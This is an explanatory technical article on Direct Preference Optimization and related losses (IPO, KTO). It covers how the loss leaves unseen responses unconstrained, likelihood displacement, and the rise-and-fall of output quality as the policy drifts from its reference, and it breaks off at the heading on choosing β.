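# Over-optimisation in Direct Preference Optimization and training with a moving reference policy

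## How preference training uses a reference policy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a model of human preferences and then trains the language model against it. Both methods treat the language model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Throughout training, they compare this policy with a reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The comparison is meant to prevent over-optimisation, in which further training improves the objective but makes the responses worse. It often fails to do so, and *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*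 (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) proposes moving the reference policy during training.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on prompts with good answers, so that the model answers a request instead of continuing it. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is very small for anything longer than a phrase, so the formulas below use its logarithm.

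The next stage, preference training, uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for win, l for lose). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source implementation, gives a minimal example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green". Real data are messier, and one of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two model-written replies and a label showing which one a person preferred.

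To learn from such labels, most methods assume that every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. DPO relies on this property. In RLHF, developers use the formula to fit a separate network, the reward model, by choosing the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable.

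### The penalised objective and the two KL divergences

RLHF then trains the policy π to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref:

maximise (average reward of responses sampled from π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy to the reference. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

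KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q over responses,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y))

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of p and q because the average is taken over outputs drawn from p. The table shows two policies that have moved away from the reference in different ways, for a prompt with three possible responses.

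| | A | B | C | KL(policy‖reference) | KL(reference‖policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy with new weight on C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Policy that has nearly dropped B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.13 |

KL(policy‖reference), often called the reverse KL, is large when the policy produces outputs that the reference hardly ever would. KL(reference‖policy), the forward KL, is large when the policy no longer produces outputs that the reference does. The RLHF penalty uses the reverse KL. Papers on drift, the distance between the trained policy and the initial reference, vary in which one they report, and the table shows that the two can rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders.

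### Over-optimisation against a learned reward

A reward model is an estimate, and enough optimisation against it will exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs labelled by this "gold" model, then optimised policies against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

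The gold score first rose and later fell, even as the proxy score went on improving. Writing d for the square root of KL(π‖π_init), where π_init is the policy before optimisation, they found that under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

with constants a and b that depend on the proxy. More preference data gave a better gold score and less over-optimisation. The KL penalty did less than its purpose would suggest: a stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller d, but the gold score at any given d was no higher, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

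They found no clean law for the effect of data size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. Because the dependence on M is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons extend the useful budget by about 2.3 nats at most in the paper's idealised model.

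### From the objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same penalised objective and solves it on paper. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over responses:

Σ π(y|x)·(r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))

Now define a distribution that tilts the reference towards high reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the normaliser, the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Some algebra, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write out in full, turns the objective into

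−β·KL(π‖π*) + β·log Z(x)

The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. So π* is the optimal policy.

The three-response reference from the table shows how much the optimal policy depends on β and on the accuracy of r. Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores C three points above A and B. The reference gives C a probability of 0.01, but the optimal policy gives it 0.17 with β = 1 and 0.80 with β = 0.5.

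Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β·log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels, and what remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of a policy and a reference. It is then enough to put the trainable policy π in the place of π* and make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

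L_DPO = −log σ(β·m)

m = (log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)) − (log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x))

The first bracket is the policy's margin, the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The second is the reference's margin. Their difference, m, is the relative margin. For a single response, β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is called the implicit reward because the policy and the reference together serve as the reward model.

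The KL penalty is no longer a separate term in the DPO loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as implicit in the use of the reference model. It enters the loss only through the reference's log-probabilities for two responses per prompt, and the choice of reference therefore matters. Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised fine-tuned model that generated the pairs. When that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune another on the chosen responses to bring the reference closer to the distribution that produced the data.

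### The gradient and its weight

Differentiating the loss with respect to the policy's parameters gives

∇L_DPO = −β·σ(−β·m)·(∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))

Each training step moves against the gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor σ(−β·m) is the pair's weight and sets the strength of that push. At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so m is zero and every pair has a weight of ½.

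Suppose β = 0.1, the default in Hugging Face's implementation, and the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, a margin of −2, which favours the rejected response. After some training the policy gives −39 and −52, a margin of 13. Then m = 13 − (−2) = 15 and β·m = 1.5, so the weight is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 0.18. That is a little over a third of its initial value of 0.5, and the pair's loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20. If training had instead produced m = −15, the weight would have been 0.82. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, which concentrates training on wrongly ordered pairs, the language model could degenerate.

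β also decides how soon the push fades. The weight falls to 0.05 once β·m reaches about 2.9, which takes a relative margin of 29 nats at β = 0.1 but only about 6 at β = 0.5. With a lower β, then, a pair goes on moving the policy for much longer. And because m depends on the reference as well as on the policy, a method that moves the reference changes the weight of every pair without touching the policy.

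### Two other losses: IPO and KTO

The loss −log σ(β·m) keeps falling as m grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show the consequence in a simple case with two responses, a reference policy that gives each a probability of ½, and judges who always prefer the same one. The Bradley–Terry model can represent certainty only as an infinite gap in reward, so the DPO optimum gives the rejected response a probability of zero for any value of β. Real data often have this form, because a pair with only one or two labels may well look unanimous even if only 80% of people would prefer y_w.

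Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the endless slope with a target:

L_IPO = (m − 1/(2β))²

IPO's target for the relative margin is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 1 nat at β = 0.5, and the loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short. In the two-response case, the optimal policy now gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2β)). This is 0.73 at β = 0.5 and approaches the reference's ½ as β grows, so β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out a drawback of giving every pair the same target, which is that IPO amplifies the signal from near-ties and damps it for pairs with an obvious winner.

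Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, dispense with pairs altogether. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single responses with a label, desirable or undesirable. The name refers to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to some reference point. In KTO the quantity judged is the log-ratio ρ = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and the reference point is z₀ = KL(π‖π_ref), the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. The loss for one response is

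λ_D·(1 − σ(β·(ρ − z₀))) if it is desirable

λ_U·(1 − σ(β·(z₀ − ρ))) if it is undesirable

where λ_D and λ_U, both 1 by default, set the relative importance of the two kinds. A desirable response lowers the loss only so far as its log-ratio rises above the average. If training raises ρ by some blunt change that shifts the policy as a whole, z₀ rises too and nothing is gained. Sampling from the policy to compute z₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, and replace any negative estimate with zero.

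KTO also reduces the influence of examples that the policy gets badly wrong towards zero, whereas DPO gives them a weight approaching 1. This protects against mislabelled data, but the policy may never learn some examples that are correctly labelled but hard. KTO matched or exceeded DPO's performance on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters.

### Offline and online training

DPO, IPO and KTO in their standard form are offline methods. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov) defines offline methods by their use of a fixed dataset of responses and preferences among them. The responses exist before training starts and don't change as the policy changes. Classical RLHF is online. The current policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the scores to update the policy, and the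 cycle repeats. Sampling makes this slow, but the feedback is on responses the policy itself produces.

In RLHF, the reward model also has to score responses unlike any in its training data, which was the case for getting rid of it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe RLHF as relying on two approximations: that numerical rewards can stand in for pairwise preferences, and that a reward model generalises to the out-of-distribution responses that the policy samples. DPO keeps the first approximation but has no separate reward model that must generalise, so there seemed to be nothing for the policy to exploit.

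The same paper argued that DPO lacks something that helps keep an RLHF policy near the reference, which is the reward model's tendency to underfit. When the labels are unanimous, only infinite rewards would fit them exactly, so in practice the reward model underfits them. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this effect. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed a slight decline in their dialogue model's win rate late in training, and they ended the DPO paper by asking whether it was over-optimisation. A year later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reported that quality rises and then falls under DPO and IPO, as it had in RLHF with a reward model.

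## Why the DPO loss leaves unseen responses uncontrolled

The loss is part of the reason quality falls during DPO training. For each pair, it depends on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities the policy gives to the chosen and rejected responses. Responses outside the pair do not enter the loss.

### Different policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The data contain a single pair, with A chosen and B rejected, so C never appears. The reference's margin is zero, so the relative margin m is log(π(A)/π(B)), which is the same for all three policies in the table.

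| Policy (A, B, C) | π(A)/π(B) | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | KL(policy‖reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 0.003, 0.001, 0.996 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.07 |

The first policy favours A, in line with the label. The second produces C more often than A and B together, and the third produces C almost every time. The pair's weight in the gradient also depends only on m. It is 0.47 for all three policies, so training corrects the third no more strongly than the first.

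Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this property likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that there are two probabilities to learn but only one equation to determine them, so the solutions form a line that runs down to the point where both probabilities are zero.

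C has the same implicit reward as B under the first policy, but under the second its implicit reward exceeds A's by β·log 2. We cannot tell from the data which is right, because nobody compared C with anything.

### What became of the KL penalty

DPO is derived from an objective whose KL penalty covers every response, yet its loss fails to restrain C. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss also follows from a second objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the data. Both objectives lead to the same loss because the derivation uses the optimal policy only at the chosen and rejected responses, where the two objectives impose the same condition.

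The optimum of the second objective is a poor policy. With t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), each response contributes π_ref(y|x)·t·log t to the penalty, and t·log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as the seen ones, the optimum gives every seen response at most 0.37 of its reference probability. In the three-response example, A and B would each have a probability of at most 0.12 and C would have at least 0.75, even if C were no better than A. The condition is easy to meet, because a prompt typically has two seen responses and a practically unlimited number of unseen ones. But training on the DPO loss does not necessarily reach this optimum. Pipano and colleagues propose replacing t·log t with a function whose minimum lies at 1 or above.

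Guo and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis by splitting the loss into a term that depends on the preference labels and a regulariser that compares the implicit rewards of two responses and is zero when those rewards are equal. The regulariser keeps the policy near the reference when it is computed over all possible pairs of responses, but ordinary DPO training computes it only on the labelled pairs, so it does not constrain other responses. If the loss with the full regulariser has an optimum, then at that optimum all unseen responses have the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability, preferred responses have a higher ratio, and dispreferred responses have a lower one. Neither (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) nor (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) satisfies this condition.

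### The null space of the preference data

In their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues state the problem for whole datasets in terms of linear algebra. Collect the log-ratios log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for every prompt and every possible response into one long vector ρ. For each pair i, define a query vector q_i with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The product q_i·ρ is then the pair's relative margin, and the loss is

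L = Σ g(β·(q_i·ρ))

where g(z) = −log σ(z) gives DPO and a squared function gives IPO.

Let Q be the matrix whose rows are the query vectors. Its null space contains every vector u with q_i·u = 0 for all pairs i. Adding such a vector to ρ doesn't change any margin, so the loss stays the same. For the summarisation data in the paper, Q has about 92,000 rows. It has a column for each possible response, and there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ possible 100-token responses over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The rank of Q can't exceed its number of rows, so the null space has almost as many dimensions as Q has columns.

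Probabilities still have to add up to one, which rules out many of the vectors. Proposition 1 of the paper, adapted from earlier work by Hejna and colleagues, gives two conditions under which valid alternatives exist:

1. The null space contains a non-zero vector that involves only responses in the data.
2. Every prompt has at least one response that is not in the data.

Infinitely many minima of the loss then place weight on out-of-distribution responses. The proof constructs them by starting from a policy at the minimum and using the vector from condition 1 to lower the log-probability of responses in the data without changing any margin. The probabilities of the other responses now sum to less than one, and the unseen response from condition 2 takes the remainder. With three responses, the third of them unseen, this could turn (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.2, 0.6).

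Rafailov and colleagues regard condition 1 as the harder one and illustrate it with an example in which one annotator prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and y₃ never appears. If the reference gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any policy that does the same minimises the loss. The paper lists (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as examples. The second is valid only as a limit, because at exactly zero both log-probabilities are minus infinity and their difference is undefined. However, (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε) does reach the minimum for any ε > 0, however small.

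Condition 1 can hold without a conflict. A single pair has the query vector (1, −1, 0), whose product with (1, 1, 0) is already zero. A conflict gives the loss a minimum that a policy can reach, whereas with one unopposed label the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) covers the case without conflicts, where each response appears in only one pair and has its own free parameter. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum exactly when the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and every chosen response keeps some probability, however little. A policy that almost always produces text from outside the data can satisfy this. Raising β can slow the approach to such a policy, but it does not remove the policy from the set of solutions.

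The DPO loss can have more than one optimum because of gaps in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the optimum is unique when the distribution that supplies the comparisons gives every response nonzero probability.

### From possible solutions to trained policies

Bad solutions exist, but training may not find them. Suppose that A, B and C each had a separate adjustable score, and a softmax converted the scores to probabilities. The gradient would then raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Starting from the uniform reference, training would reach a ratio of 3 at about (0.52, 0.17, 0.30), where C's probability has fallen slightly. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that a response absent from the data provides no preference signal, so DPO does not update the policy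 there. But in a language model, all responses share parameters instead of having separate scores, so a step that changes A and B also changes C.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the effect of shared parameters on a problem small enough to track every sequence. The policy chooses from three options three times in a row, as a language model picks successive tokens, so there are 27 possible sequences. It is a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. They fine-tuned it on three demonstrations, then trained it on a single preference between two of them, with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Besides DPO and IPO, they used Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), whose loss stops falling once the relative margin reaches a set size.

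Under all three losses, the network moved a substantial share of probability onto sequences outside the pair, mostly onto a few of them. The two sequences in the pair could lose much of their probability. The DPO runs were noisy. In one at β = 0.1, the chosen sequence kept much of its probability, and three further runs distributed the rest differently, as expected if many solutions fit equally well. The trends were similar at all three values of β. The experiment deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data, so it is little guide to the size of the effect in a language model.

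Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO controls unseen responses less well than RLHF does. According to their theorem, every policy that RLHF with PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be found by PPO. In their counterexample, the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the only preference pair ranks the first response above the second. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF cannot find it because the KL penalty rules out giving any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference.

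The second half of the theorem depends on that zero. A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, and any policy that does so is the exact RLHF optimum for some reward function that fits the pairs equally well. In practice, the two methods differ in how they handle responses missing from the pairs. In RLHF, the reward network has to score C by generalising from the pairs, and PPO applies the KL penalty to the policy's own samples, which include C as soon as the policy starts producing it.

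Xu and colleagues ran a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight responses, in which only some of the pairs were labelled. DPO raised the probability of one response not covered by the labels from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probability low. The difference was larger on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, where a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs. The DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets. PPO had an advantage on this task because its reward came from running each new program against test cases.

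### Why chosen responses lose probability

In many DPO runs, the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, and the loss improves because the rejected one's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall of the chosen responses likelihood displacement. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected one's fell throughout. The probability that the pair loses goes to other responses.

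The gradient gives an exact condition for the fall. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and the rejected log-probability. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by about

Δlog π(y_w|x) ≈ k·(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

Δlog π(y_l|x) ≈ k·(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where k is a positive number that combines the step size, β and the pair's weight. The chosen response loses probability when g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². For example, if ‖g_w‖² is 4, ‖g_l‖² is 9 and g_w·g_l is 5, the chosen log-probability changes by −k and the rejected one by −4k. The margin still grows by 3k. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient is often the longer of the two, which favours this outcome.

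The product g_w·g_l is large when the two responses have much in common. Yuan and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues (2024) had already seen the chosen response's probability fall on pairs that differ by only a few edits. Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever a chosen response drops below its reference probability. Yuan and colleagues analyse, token by token, two responses that differ in a single word. Before that word the contexts are identical, so DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel. At that word, the chosen token's probability rises. The tokens that follow are the same in both responses, and DPO pushes each one up in the context of the chosen word and down in the context of the rejected word. If, as Pal and colleagues assume, the model is less sure of these shared tokens after the rejected word, the downward push is stronger, and a longer shared ending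 lowers the chosen response's probability more.

They confirmed the pattern with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task of labelling the sentiment of short messages. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one gained probability. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the chosen one lost probability, and it lost more when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

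Overlap in wording does not fully explain displacement. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict which pairs caused displacement. They also produced displacement with single-token responses, by training each of three models on one prompt at a time. The table gives some of their results. Each probability is averaged over ten runs and is shown before training and at the point of the largest fall.

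| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, No with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of yes |

In the last row, the displacement is benign because the tokens that gained probability mean the same as the preferred one. Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when probability moves to much worse responses, such as "Yes" after training to prefer "No".

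Their explanation starts from how a language model scores possible next tokens. The model turns the text so far into a hidden vector and multiplies it by each token's own vector to get that token's score. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Subtraction removes most of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, so a token such as "Yes" may align better with the result than "No" does. Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability always rises in a single-token task, but their proof assumes the hidden vectors are fixed, which excludes this mechanism.

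For longer responses, the theory leads to a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To calculate it, the hidden vectors are summed along each response, and the squared length of the chosen response's sum is subtracted from the inner product of the two sums. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained a model on each of five subsets of 512 pairs, taken from different points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in subsets with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring subset.

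These accounts explain why the chosen response's probability falls, but not which other responses gain. Ren and Sutherland identified part of the answer, the squeezing effect. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), they showed that the push against rejected responses dominates DPO's gradient and concentrates probability on the most likely token at each position. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the third belongs to a rejected response. One large gradient step against it changes the probabilities to roughly 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The most likely token gains, and the second loses even though no label concerned it. A step of the same size against the most likely token would flatten the distribution to 0.58, 0.36 and 0.06. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this difference to explain why DPO often works better on responses sampled from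 the policy itself, because the policy tends to give the rejected ones high probability already. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where these downward pushes amplify errors fastest.

Fisch and colleagues show a possible outcome using a deliberately crude model that ignores word order. In this model, DPO moves probability towards a text that repeats a single token, the one whose count in the chosen response most exceeds its count in the rejected one. The chosen response loses probability faster when the two responses are more similar.

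The usual choice of reference is another cause. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses first, so these responses resemble samples from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is −KL(π_ref‖π). This is zero when training starts and negative once the policy differs from the reference, so some fall in the average is unavoidable. The choice of reference cannot be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in models without this fine-tuning.

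### Refusal training that produced fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues also tested displacement in a realistic safety task. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, the model generated two responses and a judge model classified each as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, they labelled it as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model ranked the pair.

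As DPO reduced the loss, the models also refused less often. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Helpfulness was not part of the training, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result.

The composition of the data can explain why the refusal rate fell. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", the two refusals had much in common, and the probability they lost went partly to answers that complied. Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose. Adding a supervised term, which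 directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less.

Xu and colleagues had seen something similar with Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels every response as safe or unsafe. Leaving out pairs whose responses had the same safety label raised the share of safe outputs after DPO from 71.8% to 95.8%. Removing these pairs also made the model less helpful, because it no longer learned which safe answers were useful from pairs of two safe responses.

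### When falling likelihood does harm

A fall in the probability of chosen responses is not necessarily a problem. A response with a log-probability of −40 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so even before preference training, nearly everything a policy writes in longer answers is absent from the data. The policy's quality depends on whether its new outputs are as good as the chosen ones, and we can't judge that from a halving in the probability of one particular text. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success at general instruction-following that this displacement is often benign in that setting.

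Some evidence suggests that the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses is part of how DPO improves a model. Rafailov and colleagues found that as the implicit reward of chosen responses fell, win rates first rose and declined only past a certain point. They conclude that likelihood must fall for the standard procedure to improve a model. This is largely because the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, so almost any change to the policy makes them less likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests a more substantive reason, which is that lowering the likelihood of rejected responses may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

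In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They then had a reward model compare the outputs with those of other chatbots. Neither a higher likelihood for chosen responses nor a wider margin between chosen and rejected ones reliably improved the results, and either could make them worse. A somewhat lower likelihood for chosen responses went with more varied outputs and better performance on new prompts, while a higher one went with better recall of facts. Keeping that likelihood high is therefore a poor goal in itself, even though a supervised term largely prevented it from falling in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*.

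Shi and colleagues identify two signs that the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses has become harmful. The first is a fall, after an initial rise, in the entropy of the policy's ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly they share probability. The entropy rises while alternatives are catching up with the chosen tokens. If it then falls, other tokens have overtaken them. The second sign is a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes outputs more random and can lead a model to switch languages mid-answer. Developers can compute both from the policy's next-token probabilities during training, before any judge has scored a sample.

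## How output quality rises and then falls as the policy drifts

Researchers can see the decline in quality by sampling responses at several stages of training and having a judge compare them with other answers. Rafailov and colleagues did this for dozens of training runs in their 2024 study of over-optimisation.

### Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned three models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained each model for one epoch, a single pass through 92,000 preference pairs, using DPO, IPO or SLiC and one of seven values of β. They sampled summaries of 256 held-out posts from the final models and from four intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the human-written one in the dataset. A policy's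 win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The researchers randomised the order of the two summaries because judge models can favour whichever comes first.

Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the square root of KL(π‖π_ref) increased. The same thing happened within single runs. Most runs with a weak KL constraint reached their best win rate after about 25% of the epoch and then got worse, while the KL divergence kept growing. At a batch size of 128, that is about 180 of 720 steps, soon after the 150-step learning-rate warm-up. The checkpoints were too far apart to locate the peak precisely, but the decline began before training repeated any pair, so repetition can't explain it.

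The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same settings, had lower win rates and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation.

DPO and SLiC behaved similarly, while IPO drifted less at the same β and over-optimised less. The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. Part of IPO's advantage may come from comparing the losses at equal β, because IPO, unlike DPO, stops at a target margin. A smaller test of DPO and SLiC with Google's Gemma2-2b on Anthropic's dialogue data gave similar curves.

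### A formula for the hump

Gao and colleagues described the gold reward score in RLHF with the formula R(d) = d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula fitted well when they replaced the gold score with the win rate. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself.

To find the peak, differentiate R and set the result to zero:

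R′(d) = a − b·log d − b = 0

d* = e^(a/b − 1)

The second derivative is −b/d, which is negative for positive b, so R has a maximum at d*. The peak height is R(d*) = b·d*. R returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is e times d*. The whole gain is therefore gone when the KL divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

For example, if R is the gain in win rate over the initial reference, and we use the invented constants a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, then R peaks at d* = e, or about 2.7.

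| KL divergence in nats | d | Gain in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 13.1 |
| 7.4 (peak) | 2.7 | 13.6 |
| 16 | 4 | 12.3 |
| 36 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the possible gain comes in the first nat of drift. The top of the curve is flat, so a policy can drift from 4 to 16 nats and lose less than one point. The peak's position is sensitive to the constants. Raising a from 0.10 to 0.11 moves it from 7.4 to 11 nats.

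The evidence for the logarithm in the formula is weaker than the evidence for the rise and fall, because a quadratic in d fits the win rates about as well. The two curves differ mostly beyond the peak. A quadratic that starts at zero loses all its gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, while the logarithmic curve does so at 7.4 times. Developers can't use either curve to predict where a new model will peak, because they have to fit the constants to runs that have already passed the peak.

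### Choosing β

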